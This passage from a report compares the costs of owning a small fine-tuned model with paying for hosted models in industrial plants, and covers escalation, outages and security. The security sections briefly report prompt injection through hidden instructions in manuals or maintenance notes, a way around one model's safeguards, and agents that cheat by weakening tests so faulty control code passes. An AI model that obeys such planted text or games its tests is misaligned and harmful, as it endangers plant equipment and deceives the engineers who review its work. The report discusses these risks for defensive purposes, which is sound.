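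## Cost of owning a small model against paying for a large one

A plant pays for a hosted model by the token, but it pays most of the cost of owning a small model upfront, and that cost hardly changes whether people ask ten questions a day or ten thousand. Owning is therefore cheaper only above a certain volume, which depends heavily on which hosted model the small one replaces.

### What each option costs

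For a hosted model, the monthly cost is

hosted cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + upkeep of the connection

Providers quote prices per million tokens and charge several times as much for output as for input. They charge much less for cached input, the part of a prompt stored from an earlier request. OpenAI's rate card for enterprise customers lists GPT-6 Sol, its middle model, at $2 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. Processing in a chosen region costs 10% more. A higher reasoning setting doesn't change the price per token but can use many more tokens.

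For a model the plant owns, the monthly cost is

owned cost = (computer + training set + first tuning) / months of use + electricity + retraining + upkeep + downtime

Some costs are the same for both. Either model needs software that connects it to the compiler or the machine, a held-out test, and an engineer who reviews its work.

The cost of writing a training set is easy to underestimate. Kang and colleagues had a PLC programmer write instructions for 14,124 ladder diagram units. At an assumed three minutes each and $80 an hour, that work would have taken about 700 hours and cost about $56,000. The computing for a LoRA run costs far less, for example $30 for ten hours on a graphics processor rented at $3 an hour.

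### The Carnegie Mellon study

A much-cited estimate of the payback time comes from Carnegie Mellon University. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, compared nine open models with hosted ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. For each open model they worked out how many tokens the hardware could produce in a month, what a provider would charge for the same number, and how soon the difference would pay for the graphics card:

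monthly capacity = tokens per second × operating hours × 3,600

hosted cost = capacity × (input price + 2 × output price) / 3

payback in months = card price / (hosted cost − electricity)

The second formula treats two thirds of all tokens as output.

Pan and colleagues priced the RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, at $2,000. Running Qwen3-30B, it generates 180 tokens per second, or 114.0 million tokens a month. (That figure matches 22 working days of eight hours, although the paper's text says 20.) The same monthly volume would have cost $808 with GPT-5, which was then priced at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Electricity for the card costs $15 a month, so the card pays for itself in 2.5 months. Compared with Claude Opus 4, at $15 and $75, it takes about ten days. Across the three models of roughly 30 billion parameters and all the hosted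 models, the payback time ranges from 0.3 to 3 months.

The formulas hold only for a card that runs at full speed all day, but Pan and colleagues also recommend these models to small firms that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, and quote the same payback period of 0.3 to 3 months. Such a firm would use less than 9% of the card's capacity. GPT-5 would cost it about $71 a month for 10 million tokens, so the $2,000 card would take 28 months to pay back, not counting electricity and staff. Against Claude Opus 4, the most expensive model in the comparison, it would take 3.6 months.

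Industrial requests usually contain far more input than output, which lengthens the payback further. With 2,000 tokens of procedures and signal lists in the prompt and 400 tokens in the answer, 10 million tokens would have cost $27 on GPT-5, and the card would take more than six years to pay for itself.

The hardware cost also covers only the card, not the rest of the computer. Pan and colleagues list personnel and maintenance among the costs of running a model on site, but they omit both from their formulas and leave them for future work. The paper's introduction is more cautious than the advice to small firms, describing ownership as viable mainly for organisations that process at least 50 million tokens a month or must keep their data in one place.

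### The same sum in December 2026

The card has become much more expensive since the study. The cheapest RTX 5090 at the American retailer Newegg cost $6,599 on 15 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported that graphics card prices rose by an average of 35% in three months. Schilling's *GeForce RTX 5090*, an undated German news item, reports that the card's price is falling again, so a buyer should check the current price.

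Prices for hosted models now vary widely. *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (18 November 2026) lists OpenAI's newest mid-tier model, GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, close to what GPT-5 cost in 2025. OpenAI's small hosted model, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, September 2026).

A plant can also pay a provider by the token for a small open model. This is the fairest comparison with owning one, because the model is the same and only the computer differs. *AI API Pricing September 2026* (2026) lists GPT-OSS-20B, which also runs on an RTX 5090, at $0.08 and $0.35. The price list is unsigned, so it is only a rough guide.

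The table repeats the study's calculation with the same mix of input and output, and it excludes electricity and staff costs. The first row uses the 2025 card price, and the others use $6,599.

| Hosted model | Bill for 10 million tokens | Payback at 10 million a month | Payback at 114 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, September 2025 | $71 | 28 months | 2.5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | $367 | 18 months | 1.6 months |
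| GPT-6.2 Sol | $73 | 7.5 years | 7.9 months |
| GPT-6 Luna | $3.67 | 150 years | 13 years |
| GPT-OSS-20B, rented | $2.60 | More than 200 years | 19 years |

For a small firm, the card still pays for itself within two years only when compared with Astra, the most expensive of these models at $10 and $50. Compared with the two cheap models, the card would wear out before it paid for itself, even if it ran at full speed every working day. Electricity makes this worse, because the study's $15 a month would be more than a third of the Luna bill at full load and about half of the bill for the rented small model.

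### Paying for an idle machine

The cost per token on a plant's own computer depends on how busy the computer is. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) measured four small models on gaming cards and reports electricity costs 40 to 200 times lower than the price of cheap hosted models. Its lowest figure for a single RTX 5090, $0.0015 per million tokens, comes from a test with 128 requests running at once.

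A plant with one user at a time is far from that. The 7-billion-parameter model that Zähl and colleagues tested on a smaller gaming card used 2.48 J per output token, or 0.69 kWh per million tokens. That electricity costs $0.08 at the $0.12 per kWh that Knoop and Holtmann use for the United States, and $0.28 at the $0.40 they use for Germany and Italy. The higher figure is most of the $0.35 that a provider charges for a million output tokens from the rented model, a price that also covers hardware and staff.

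Knoop and Holtmann's payback times also depend on volume. At 30 million tokens a day, an RTX 5090 bought for $2,000 pays for itself in 292 days against GPT-5 nano, a cheap hosted model of 2025. At 1 million a day, it takes 8,772 days, or 24 years. They call 30 million tokens a day moderate use for a small team or department, but fifty engineers who each send 20 requests a day, at 2,400 tokens per request, use 2.4 million. At today's card price, the card would pay for itself against GPT-6 Luna in about two years at 30 million tokens a day.

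Rented hardware also costs money while it is idle. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language model use in companies, counts graphics processors in whole units and sets the minimum at the number needed to hold one copy of the model, however few requests arrive. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), dividing the hourly cost of the hardware by its maximum output makes every self-hosted model look permanently cheaper than the hosted ones, in one case by more than 50 times. Once the calculation includes idle time, a self-hosted Mixtral model is more expensive than Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 below about 1.5 to 2 requests per second. Smaller models break even at less than one request per second, but only if the company already has the hardware. The comparison uses the providers' list prices, so discounts would raise these thresholds.

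### A three-year budget

No manufacturer seems to have published a full budget for a fine-tuned small model. The closest thing to one is the computing time for the Hitachi car-repair model, which would cost about $17,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. The paper on that model gives no figure for the engineers' time.

The illustrative budget below covers one workstation and one task. It assumes that an engineer's time costs $80 an hour and electricity costs $0.15 per kWh.

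| Item | Assumption | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation | $6,600 card, $2,400 for the rest | $9,000 |
| Electricity | 100 W on average, always on | $400 |
| Training set | 1,000 examples, six minutes each | $8,000 |
| Retraining and testing | Six rounds of 20 hours | $9,600 |
| Upkeep | Four hours a month | $11,500 |
| Total | | $38,500 |

This comes to about $1,070 a month, three quarters of it for engineers' time. The card, the only hardware in the Carnegie Mellon calculation, accounts for about a sixth. A plant with an experienced administrator might halve the upkeep, while one that has to hire a specialist would pay far more.

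The table leaves out downtime. If the workstation fails and a new one takes a week to arrive, an engineering office is merely inconvenienced, but a production line that waits for the model's commands may lose more than the whole budget. The production line therefore needs a spare workstation, which adds another $9,000.

A request with 2,000 input and 400 output tokens costs $0.04 on GPT-6 Astra, $0.008 on GPT-6.2 Sol and $0.0004 on GPT-6 Luna. To save $1,070 a month, a plant would have to move this many requests to its own model:

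| Hosted model replaced | Requests a month to break even |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 134,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.7 million |
| GPT-OSS-20B, rented | 1.9 million |

The last row assumes that the plant would also tune the rented model. The training costs then cancel out, so to break even, owning has to save only the $580 a month that the plant spends on the workstation, its electricity and its upkeep. A provider may charge more to host a model with the plant's own adapter, which would lower the threshold.

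Fifty engineers who together send 1,000 requests a day make 22,000 requests in a month of 22 working days. That would cost $880 on Astra, $176 on Sol and about $9 on Luna. All three cost less than owning a small model, although Astra comes close. Owning would match Luna's cost only at about one request per second, day and night.

### Falling prices

These thresholds keep rising because the price of a given quality of answer keeps falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold each year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question. The cost falls fastest just after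 a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

This changes the payback calculation, which assumes that the hosted bill stays the same. If the price falls smoothly by a factor of r each year, the total of all future bills for the same work is

total future bills = current monthly bill × 12 / ln r

If prices fall 13-fold a year (r = 13), all future bills add up to 4.7 months of the current bill. A computer that would take longer than 4.7 months to pay back at today's prices would therefore never pay back. The payback time against GPT-5 at full load would rise from 2.5 months to about three and a half, and a small firm whose payback time is 28 months at today's prices would never recover its money. If prices fall 4.7-fold a year, the limit is 7.8 months.

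Actual API prices fall in steps, and only for customers who change models. According to the forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less*, OpenAI cut the output price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $6 to $1.20 per million tokens on 30 July 2026. Its successor was released in September at $0.50, a twelfth of the price before the July cut. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new Luna, at higher reasoning settings, matched GPT-5.6 Sol at about a hundredth of the cost. A plant that stayed on the middle model in OpenAI's range would have seen none of these savings, since GPT-6.2 Sol costs about as much as GPT-5 did.

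The 13-fold figure may not hold for a factory, because it comes from benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, which Roodman and Bye call an imperfect proxy for market costs. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes yearly falls of 3-fold and 24.5-fold for two mathematics tests, and of 10- to 1,000-fold in another analysis. Every change of model also requires another round of testing, at perhaps 20 hours or $1,600. That equals nine months of token bills for the fifty engineers on Sol, so it makes sense to switch once a year rather than each time a new model is announced.

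The owner of a small model also benefits as open models improve. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models of any kind by a year or less. A plant can run a better model on the card it already owns, but it has to train a new adapter each time. A provider can also sell access to the same open model by the token.

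A plant can still save money by buying its own computer if the computer is busy from the first month. But if the savings are expected only in the second and third years, they depend on the price of hosted models no longer falling.

### Where owning still pays

The case for owning a small model is strongest when a steady stream of requests would otherwise need an expensive hosted model. A machine that needs a command every ten seconds generates about 259,000 requests a month. With a 2,000-token prompt and a 40-token reply, those requests cost $5,700 a month on Astra, $1,140 on Sol and $57 on Luna. Owning a small model saves nothing if Luna chooses the right command often enough. If only Astra does, a tuned small model that matches it on this task recovers its whole first-year budget within a few months.

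Caching weakens the case for owning a small model in these repetitive jobs, because most of the prompt stays the same between requests. If the provider charges the cached rate for 1,800 of the 2,000 tokens, the Sol bill falls from $1,140 to about $250. The case for owning is stronger when several machines share one workstation, because only the hosted bill grows with each added machine.

Narrow reading tasks are another candidate for an owned small model. In the insurer's tests, tuned small models read forms better than GPT-4.1 did, so the plant might save on errors as well as tokens. But the volume has to be large. Labelling a million old work orders of 1,000 tokens each, with a 50-token answer for each, would cost about $125 on Luna, which is too little to justify buying a computer for a single archive clean-up.

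Equipment vendors can spread the cost of a tuned model over many customers. The training set and retraining in the budget above cost $17,600, which is under $18 per plant for a vendor that sells the model to 1,000 plants. This may be part of the reason Rockwell is interested in a model of its own. The customer then needs only a computer to run the model, and an engineering office may already have a workstation with a suitable graphics card.

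For writing control code, token prices matter much less than the engineer's time. Suppose a tool like SemaPLC writes one program with the 48 long, mostly cached requests assumed in the energy estimate. The program would cost about $0.90 on GPT-6.2 Sol and $6 on GPT-6 Astra. Five minutes of an engineer's time cost $6.70. The cost that matters is

cost per accepted program = attempts × (tokens per attempt + review time per attempt)

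Review time accounts for most of the cost, so the model whose programs need the least checking and correction is usually the cheapest, even at ten times the token price. The tuned Mitsubishi model would probably do badly on this measure, judging by its users' complaints. An owned model's free tokens would save money only if its programs needed as little checking and correction as those of the best hosted model.

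## Using small and large models together

A plant can use different models for different tasks. For example, a system like SemaPLC sends about 48 requests to write one control program, and a small model could handle some of them while a large model handles the rest.

### The argument for small models

The best-known case for dividing the work this way is *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a June 2025 position paper by Belcak and other Nvidia researchers. It argues that small models should handle most of the calls made by agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly, often to operate other software, until a task is done. It reserves large models for open conversation and general reasoning.

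An agent's calls to a language model are mostly narrow and repetitive. The agent's software wraps each call in a long prompt that confines the model to one job, so most of a general model's abilities go unused. Another program usually has to read the reply, so a general model's tendency to write in many formats causes problems when it uses the wrong one.

They also argue that small models are already capable enough. One of their examples is xLAM-2-8B, a Salesforce model with 8 billion parameters that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. None of their examples involves a factory task.

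Their third point is that running a 7-billion-parameter model takes a tenth to a thirtieth of the response time, energy and computation of a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters. The energy estimate looks optimistic, since Niu and colleagues measured only a 7.3-fold difference in energy per token between models with 1 and 70 billion parameters.

Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could replace large ones for 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, an agent that imitates a software company, 40% in the workflow tool Open Operator and 70% in Cradle, which operates computer programs through the screen. They based these estimates on the kinds of calls each agent makes and did not test them by swapping in small models.

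The paper states that its views are the authors' own, but Nvidia has a commercial interest in the argument. It sells the graphics processors that companies would buy to run their own models, although it also supplies the data centres that run the large ones. Nvidia's blog post *How Small Language Models Are Key to Scalable Agentic AI*, from August 2025, recommends the company's Nemotron models and NeMo software for switching to small models.

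### Moving calls to small models

The paper sets out a procedure for moving an existing agent from a large model to small ones:

1. Record every call that isn't part of a conversation with a person, including the prompt, the answer and any tool calls. Encrypt the records and restrict access to them.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove personal and confidential details.
3. Use clustering software, which groups similar texts, to find the jobs that recur.
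4. Choose candidate small models for each job by ability, licence and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune each candidate on the examples for its job, usually with LoRA or QLoRA. The small model can also learn to imitate the large model's answers.
6. Retrain the small models and the router as new records come in.

The list has no held-out test, so a plant should add one after step 5 to compare the tuned model with the large one before switching. Collecting the examples can also take a long time. If fifty engineers together send 1,000 requests a day and one job accounts for 5% of them, collecting 10,000 examples of that job takes 200 working days.

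Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, took a similar approach for a home-care agency's scheduling software, which decides whether to offer a shift to each caregiver. Wang first refined the prompt on GPT-5.4-nano, a cheap hosted model, because changing a prompt takes minutes and retraining takes days. One early version approved only 2 of 49 caregivers, and a one-line change raised that to 40. Once the behaviour was stable, Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 11,621 recorded decisions.

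The tuned model matched the recorded decision in 91.3% of 880 held-out cases. When GPT-5.4-nano was given 150 of its prompts a second time, it repeated its earlier answer only 72.7% of the time. The untuned Qwen3-8B gave unusable output in 23% of cases, and a tuned 4-billion-parameter version did so in 12%. The 12% figure contradicts the Nvidia post's claim that a small model trained on a single format won't produce malformed output.

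A professional scheduler, who didn't know which model had made which decision, sided with the tuned model in 48 of 77 disagreements. However, the tuned model approved 27.3% of the caregivers the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9% for the original. In a plant, wrongly approving a command is usually worse than wrongly refusing one. Wang estimates that the tuned model costs about a seventh as much if its graphics processor is always busy. Wang has not yet tried it on live requests.

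### Objections and later tests

The most common objection to using small models is that a large model of the same generation will do better on any task because it understands language and the world better. Belcak and colleagues reply that fine-tuning can close the gap on a single task, and that agents break problems into steps too simple for that broader understanding to matter.

Later tests support the reply only where something other than the small model breaks the task into steps. In *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026) tested models on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in simulated everyday apps. When models had to plan and carry out whole tasks, none with fewer than 5 billion parameters completed more than 5.9% of the standard tasks, while a 12-billion-parameter model completed 73%.

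Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, changed the software around the model without changing its weights. On one of their seven office tasks, handling a company's budget requests, Gemma 4 26B scored 75.0% in software designed for a large model, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.3% in the same software. An automated optimiser then gave Gemma a fixed plan, fewer tools and a check that blocked repeated messages. Its score rose to 98.3%, at 8% of the large model's cost. Across 21 pairings of task and small model, 16 improved significantly and seven matched the large model. The method worked best on repetitive workflows and with the stronger small models.

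Another objection is that a central server is cheaper because many customers keep it busy, while a specialist model often sits idle. Belcak and colleagues call this view valid and the question open, though they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help small models. For a plant with few users, the central server is cheaper in the previous section's three-year budget.

Cost estimates often leave out the staff who keep the models running. Sharing one base model among several adapters saves memory but not labour. Based on the earlier budget, training sets and retraining for five more tasks would cost about $88,000 over three years, so a plant should probably tune a model only for its one or two busiest jobs.

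It is unclear from usage data whether companies are adopting small models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models. According to *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, the report showed models with fewer than 15 billion parameters losing share. The post objects that the data leave out models people run on their own computers, as a plant would. Mozilla.ai promotes its own tool for tracking such use.

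### A large model that hands out the work

The closest industrial test of a mixed system comes from power grids. In *One Request, Multiple Experts*, a study led from Tsinghua University, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for operators of local distribution networks. An operator might ask for the peak voltage in one district on a given day. A large general model, the planner, splits the request into subtasks: fetch the network model, fetch the day's data, simulate the power flow and find the peak. For each subtask, a general model translates the planner's plain description into a command for a specialist tool. Another general model writes the final answer.

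Most of the specialists are ordinary programs, such as a simulator and an optimiser. The exception is a Qwen3-8B model that edits the file describing the network, for example when an operator wants to know how new solar panels would affect it. The researchers fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 1,680 examples that one large model wrote and another checked.

All of the tuned model's files had the correct format. The edits themselves were correct in 88% of cases, and in 98% when a translator first put the request into the form used in training. The untuned Qwen3-8B did badly on both measures, and two general models, Alibaba's qwen-plus (September 2025) and DeepSeek-V3, scored well below the tuned one. The effect on the whole system was smaller with qwen-plus than with DeepSeek:

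| Set-up | Correct results, qwen-plus | Correct results, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| General model in place of the tuned one | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| Tuned model without its translator | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| One general model calling every tool itself | 65.0% | 66.7% |

With qwen-plus, removing the translator hurt performance more than removing the tuned model, so a plant copying this design should put as much care into the form of the requests as into the training. The test was small, with 40 requests run three times each on standard test networks, so the 6.6-point gap between the first two rows is eight runs out of 120. The slowest type of request took about 41 seconds, which is acceptable on a grid that issues commands every 15 minutes. The researchers require an operator to inspect any operation on critical equipment before it goes ahead.

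Radovič and colleagues tested a design that uses the large model less. The large model writes one program for the whole task, and this program runs on the user's device. When a step depends on the meaning of text, the program sends a single question to a small local model. In a plant, the question might be whether a maintenance note describes a leak.

Letting programs query a small model raised the share of completed tasks by 2.2 to 14.9 percentage points. With the best planner, completion rose from 45.8% to 60.7%, but the same planner reached 81.0% when it read all the data itself. A 2-billion-parameter model answered the queries about as well as a 9-billion-parameter one. The best planner, Qwen3.6-27B, can run on a workstation, so a plant could keep the whole system on site.

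### What escalation costs and misses

The reverse arrangement starts with the small model and passes a request on only when something looks wrong. This is escalation, and the recipient can be a larger model or a person. Suppose a small call costs 1 and a large call costs 20, which is the price ratio between GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2 Sol. If the system escalates 15% of calls, the average cost is

1 + 0.15 × 20 = 4

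or a fifth of sending everything to the large model. The 15% is an assumption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives 10% to 30% as common rates but says nobody has verified them across different uses.

Suppose also that the small model gets 10% of requests wrong, and the trigger for escalation catches 70% of those errors. Of every 100 requests, seven errors go to the large model and three pass unseen. The other eight escalated requests had correct answers, so the plant pays for them unnecessarily. A stricter trigger catches more errors and raises the bill. The third row below assumes one that catches 90% of errors by escalating 30% of calls:

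| Trigger | Average cost | Errors that pass unseen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| Catches 70% of errors, escalates 15% of calls | 4 | 3% |
| Catches 90% of errors, escalates 30% of calls | 7 | 1% |

The large model's own errors add to the total. If it fails on a tenth of the 15 escalated requests, the total in the second row rises from 3% to 4.5%. It will probably fail more often on escalated requests than on ordinary ones, because low-confidence requests tend to be difficult, as *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) points out.

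The cost of 1 for a small call assumes the plant pays per call. Fifty engineers making 22,000 requests a month would cut their monthly Sol bill from $176 to about $26 by sending only 15% of them to Sol. That saving of about $150 a month is far too little to pay for their own workstation. In the Stanford simulation, this kind of routing also saved energy.

### Triggers that work in a plant

Failed checks are the most dependable trigger for escalation because they don't rely on the model's assessment of its own answer. In the Mitsubishi study, 14 of 100 programs from the tuned model with retrieval still failed to compile after two repairs. Escalating those would roughly match the 15% in the example. But by the earlier rough estimate, 12 to 38 of the 86 programs that compiled were also wrong, so the compiler would have caught only 27% to 54% of the faulty programs. A simulation or a test on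 a software controller would catch more.

Retries after a failed check should be limited. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on tool calls that had just failed. With the failed call and its error message in the prompt, the probability of choosing the same call again, out of four options, rose from 6% to 54%. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats even more common, because the same prompt produces the same answer. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed about three quarters of the effect. The effect is probably weaker in larger models, and the 16-billion-parameter Mitsubishi model repaired many of its programs. One or two repair attempts followed by escalation, with a description of the fault, seems a sensible limit.

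Ordinary software can spot many unfamiliar inputs before the small model runs by checking for a supplier, alarm code or machine that doesn't appear in the training examples. Such a check would have caught the foreign cheques that the insurer's tuned model misdated. It is less useful for a familiar alarm in an unfamiliar situation, such as a sensor message that arrives while a technician has the guard open.

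Low confidence is the weakest of the three triggers. The system can measure confidence by the probability the model gives its answer, a score the model states, or agreement between repeated answers. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested stated confidence on 2,100 grading decisions in education. For one of three small models, Gemini Lite, the scores varied too little for any threshold to bring the results close to the large model's. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (2025) notes that the usual threshold rule gives no formal guarantee of reliability.

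A plant can set a threshold with about 100 of its own labelled cases, using the method in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026). It runs both models on every case, simulates each possible threshold, and accepts one only if the combined system performs almost as well as the large model alone. If no threshold qualifies, every request goes to the large model.

Any trigger has to act before the command reaches the machine. *SecondChance* (2026) tested how well agents undo errors already made, and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, fully recovered in 16% of cases unaided and 27% with a plan.

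The large model also has to handle the escalated cases better than the small one, which isn't certain for unexpected machine events. In the Stuttgart test, untuned GPT-4o handled only 13 of 32 such events correctly. Newer models may do much better, but a person should receive these escalations until the plant has tested a large model on its own events.

### When the network is down

Without a connection, a small model on site keeps working but can't escalate requests to a hosted one. Letting it answer everything is dangerous. In the worked example, undetected errors would rise from 3% to 10%, at a time when the plant may already have other problems. The escalation triggers should stay on, and the requests they catch should be sent elsewhere.

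Work orders and questions about old records can wait in a queue. An engineer who needs code can wait or use a larger open model on a workstation. If 15% of commands are escalated, a machine that needs one every ten seconds would require an operator's decision 54 times an hour. Such a machine needs a simpler fixed program to fall back on, or a safe stop.

The design affects how much of the system keeps working during an outage. The grid assistant needs a general model to plan, translate and summarise, so if that model is hosted, the whole assistant stops even though its tuned Qwen3-8B could still run. In the design from Radovič and colleagues, a program that the large model has already written can keep running and querying the local model. Only new or failed programs have to wait. A plant can test its system by disconnecting the network during a planned stop and replaying recorded requests,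 including some that should trigger an escalation.

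## Security, supply and legal duties

The provider of a hosted model holds some of the plant's data and can switch off the service, whereas a plant that runs a model on site has to secure it, update it and take responsibility for its mistakes.

### What leaves the plant

Everything in a hosted model's prompt leaves the site. A question about a manual may include a few pages, but a request for control code includes much more because the software adds signal lists, existing programs and compiler messages. A coding agent's request can be as long as a short novel, and a tool that sends dozens of them for each program will soon send out most of a small project. Signal lists and interlock conditions are also a security risk because they show an attacker which inputs prevent a machine from running.

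A contract can limit what the provider does with the data a plant sends it. The plant needs to know whether the provider trains on its requests, how long and in which country it stores them, and who can read them. In 2025, OpenAI did not train on API customers' data by default and kept their requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Some customers could arrange for it to store nothing.

A provider may have to break a promise to delete data for reasons outside its control. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. According to OpenAI, the order did not apply to API customers with a zero-retention agreement. An agreement to store nothing therefore protects data better than an agreement to delete it. Neither agreement helps a firm whose customers forbid it to send their code to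 outsiders.

Private hosting changes who handles the data. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through a customer's existing cloud account, which can keep requests away from the model's developer, although the cloud company still processes them. A plant can also run an open model, including one it has tuned, on a rented server, but in both arrangements the data leaves the building.

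A model that runs on site can also leak data. The Mitsubishi system ran its tuned model locally but sent every retrieval request to a cloud service. Several of the studies had a hosted model write the training examples, and a plant that does this sends out part of its archive once, at the start. The tuned model can also reproduce passages from its training data, so the adapter is as confidential as the programs it was trained on, and it is small enough to email. An equipment vendor that trains one model on many customers' programs has to make sure that one customer can't extract another's code.

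### When a model disappears

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected security partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign national, including its own employees. The government was acting on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, including Americans. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

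The models were offline for 18 days, as much downtime as a service with 99.9% uptime would have in about 49 years.

AlternativeTo's *Anthropic disables all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 model access* reports that Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the damage to customers. A plant that had already tested one of them on its own task could have switched the same day. Customers who used Fable 5 through private hosting on Amazon, Google or Microsoft also lost access, and on 30 June Anthropic promised them only to restore it as quickly as possible.

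Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique described in the Amazon report, and the filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. A plant that writes control code with Fable 5 would have needed to rerun its tests in July, even though the model's name had not changed since June.

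A similar interruption could happen again. The US government reportedly asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a smaller group of approved companies, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the resulting system as licensing in practice, under a framework that the government had still not published. Outsiders could not be certain which models it covered. Both cases involved a provider's newest and strongest models, so a plant that relies on an older or cheaper model is probably at less risk.

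Nobody can withdraw a model in this way once a plant has downloaded it, because developers lose control of weights when they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The plant should still keep its own copy of the base model, because its adapter is useless without that file and the developer may stop offering it. The plant also has no guarantee of a next version. A replacement graphics card or a new engineer who understands the system may be harder to get than another model.

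A plant that uses a hosted model can get similar protection by keeping a second model ready, preferably from another provider. Testing the second model once a year costs about $1,600, by the earlier estimate.

### Securing a model on site

Under IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for industrial security, a plant divides its network into zones of equipment with the same security needs and controls each connection between zones, called a conduit. A hosted assistant needs a conduit from the engineering office to the internet. If the assistant can also load programs onto controllers, the engineer's workstation connects the internet to the machines, and the machines' security depends on how well the plant protects that workstation.

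A local model needs no permanent internet connection, but the software that runs it still needs updates. These programs are young and change quickly. In 2024 the security firm Wiz found a flaw in Ollama, one of the most popular, that let an attacker who could reach the server overwrite files and run their own code. Model files can also be dangerous, because Python's pickle, an older format for storing weights, can run code when a computer loads the file. The newer safetensors format holds only the weights and a description of them.

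On an isolated network, someone has to watch for such flaws, carry each fix in by hand and check it before installing it. Software updates and new graphics cards can both change the model's answers, so the held-out test has to be run again after each change. Operators are therefore tempted to leave a working system alone for years. A provider of hosted models fixes its own servers, usually without the customer noticing.

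IEC 62443 also divides security work among the plant, the firm that installs the system and the supplier of each product. A plant that buys a finished model from a controller vendor can expect the vendor to track flaws and issue fixes, but if it tunes its own model, it takes on much of the supplier's job, which few plants have the staff to do.

Attackers can also hide instructions in documents that a model reads, such as a supplier's manual or a maintenance note, and the model may follow them as if the engineer had written them. Gray Swan, an American AI security company, reported in March 2026 on a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks of this kind on 13 frontier models. Every model was vulnerable to some of the attacks. The contest did not include fine-tuned small models, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better. It is safest to assume that some hidden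 instructions will work on either type of model, so the model should have access only to the functions its job requires.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies warn in particular about process models that drift from the real process over time and AI that bypasses safety procedures. Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the four principles as understanding AI's risks, questioning whether a use is justified, setting up governance with continuous testing, and building in human oversight and incident plans. The guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and applies to both on-site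 and hosted models.

### How the model behaves

A small model that can only write Structured Text or choose among twelve commands can do less harm outside its task than a general agent with access to email and the internet. But its size is a poor guide to how it behaves within the task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reports how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper Google model, cheated in 62.8%. An agent that writes control code could cheat by weakening a test so that a faulty program passes.

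The tracker included no fine-tuned small models, so it gives no direct evidence about what a plant would run on site. Its results do suggest that a cheaper model isn't necessarily safer. Providers don't publish the sizes of the tracked models, and they train them differently.

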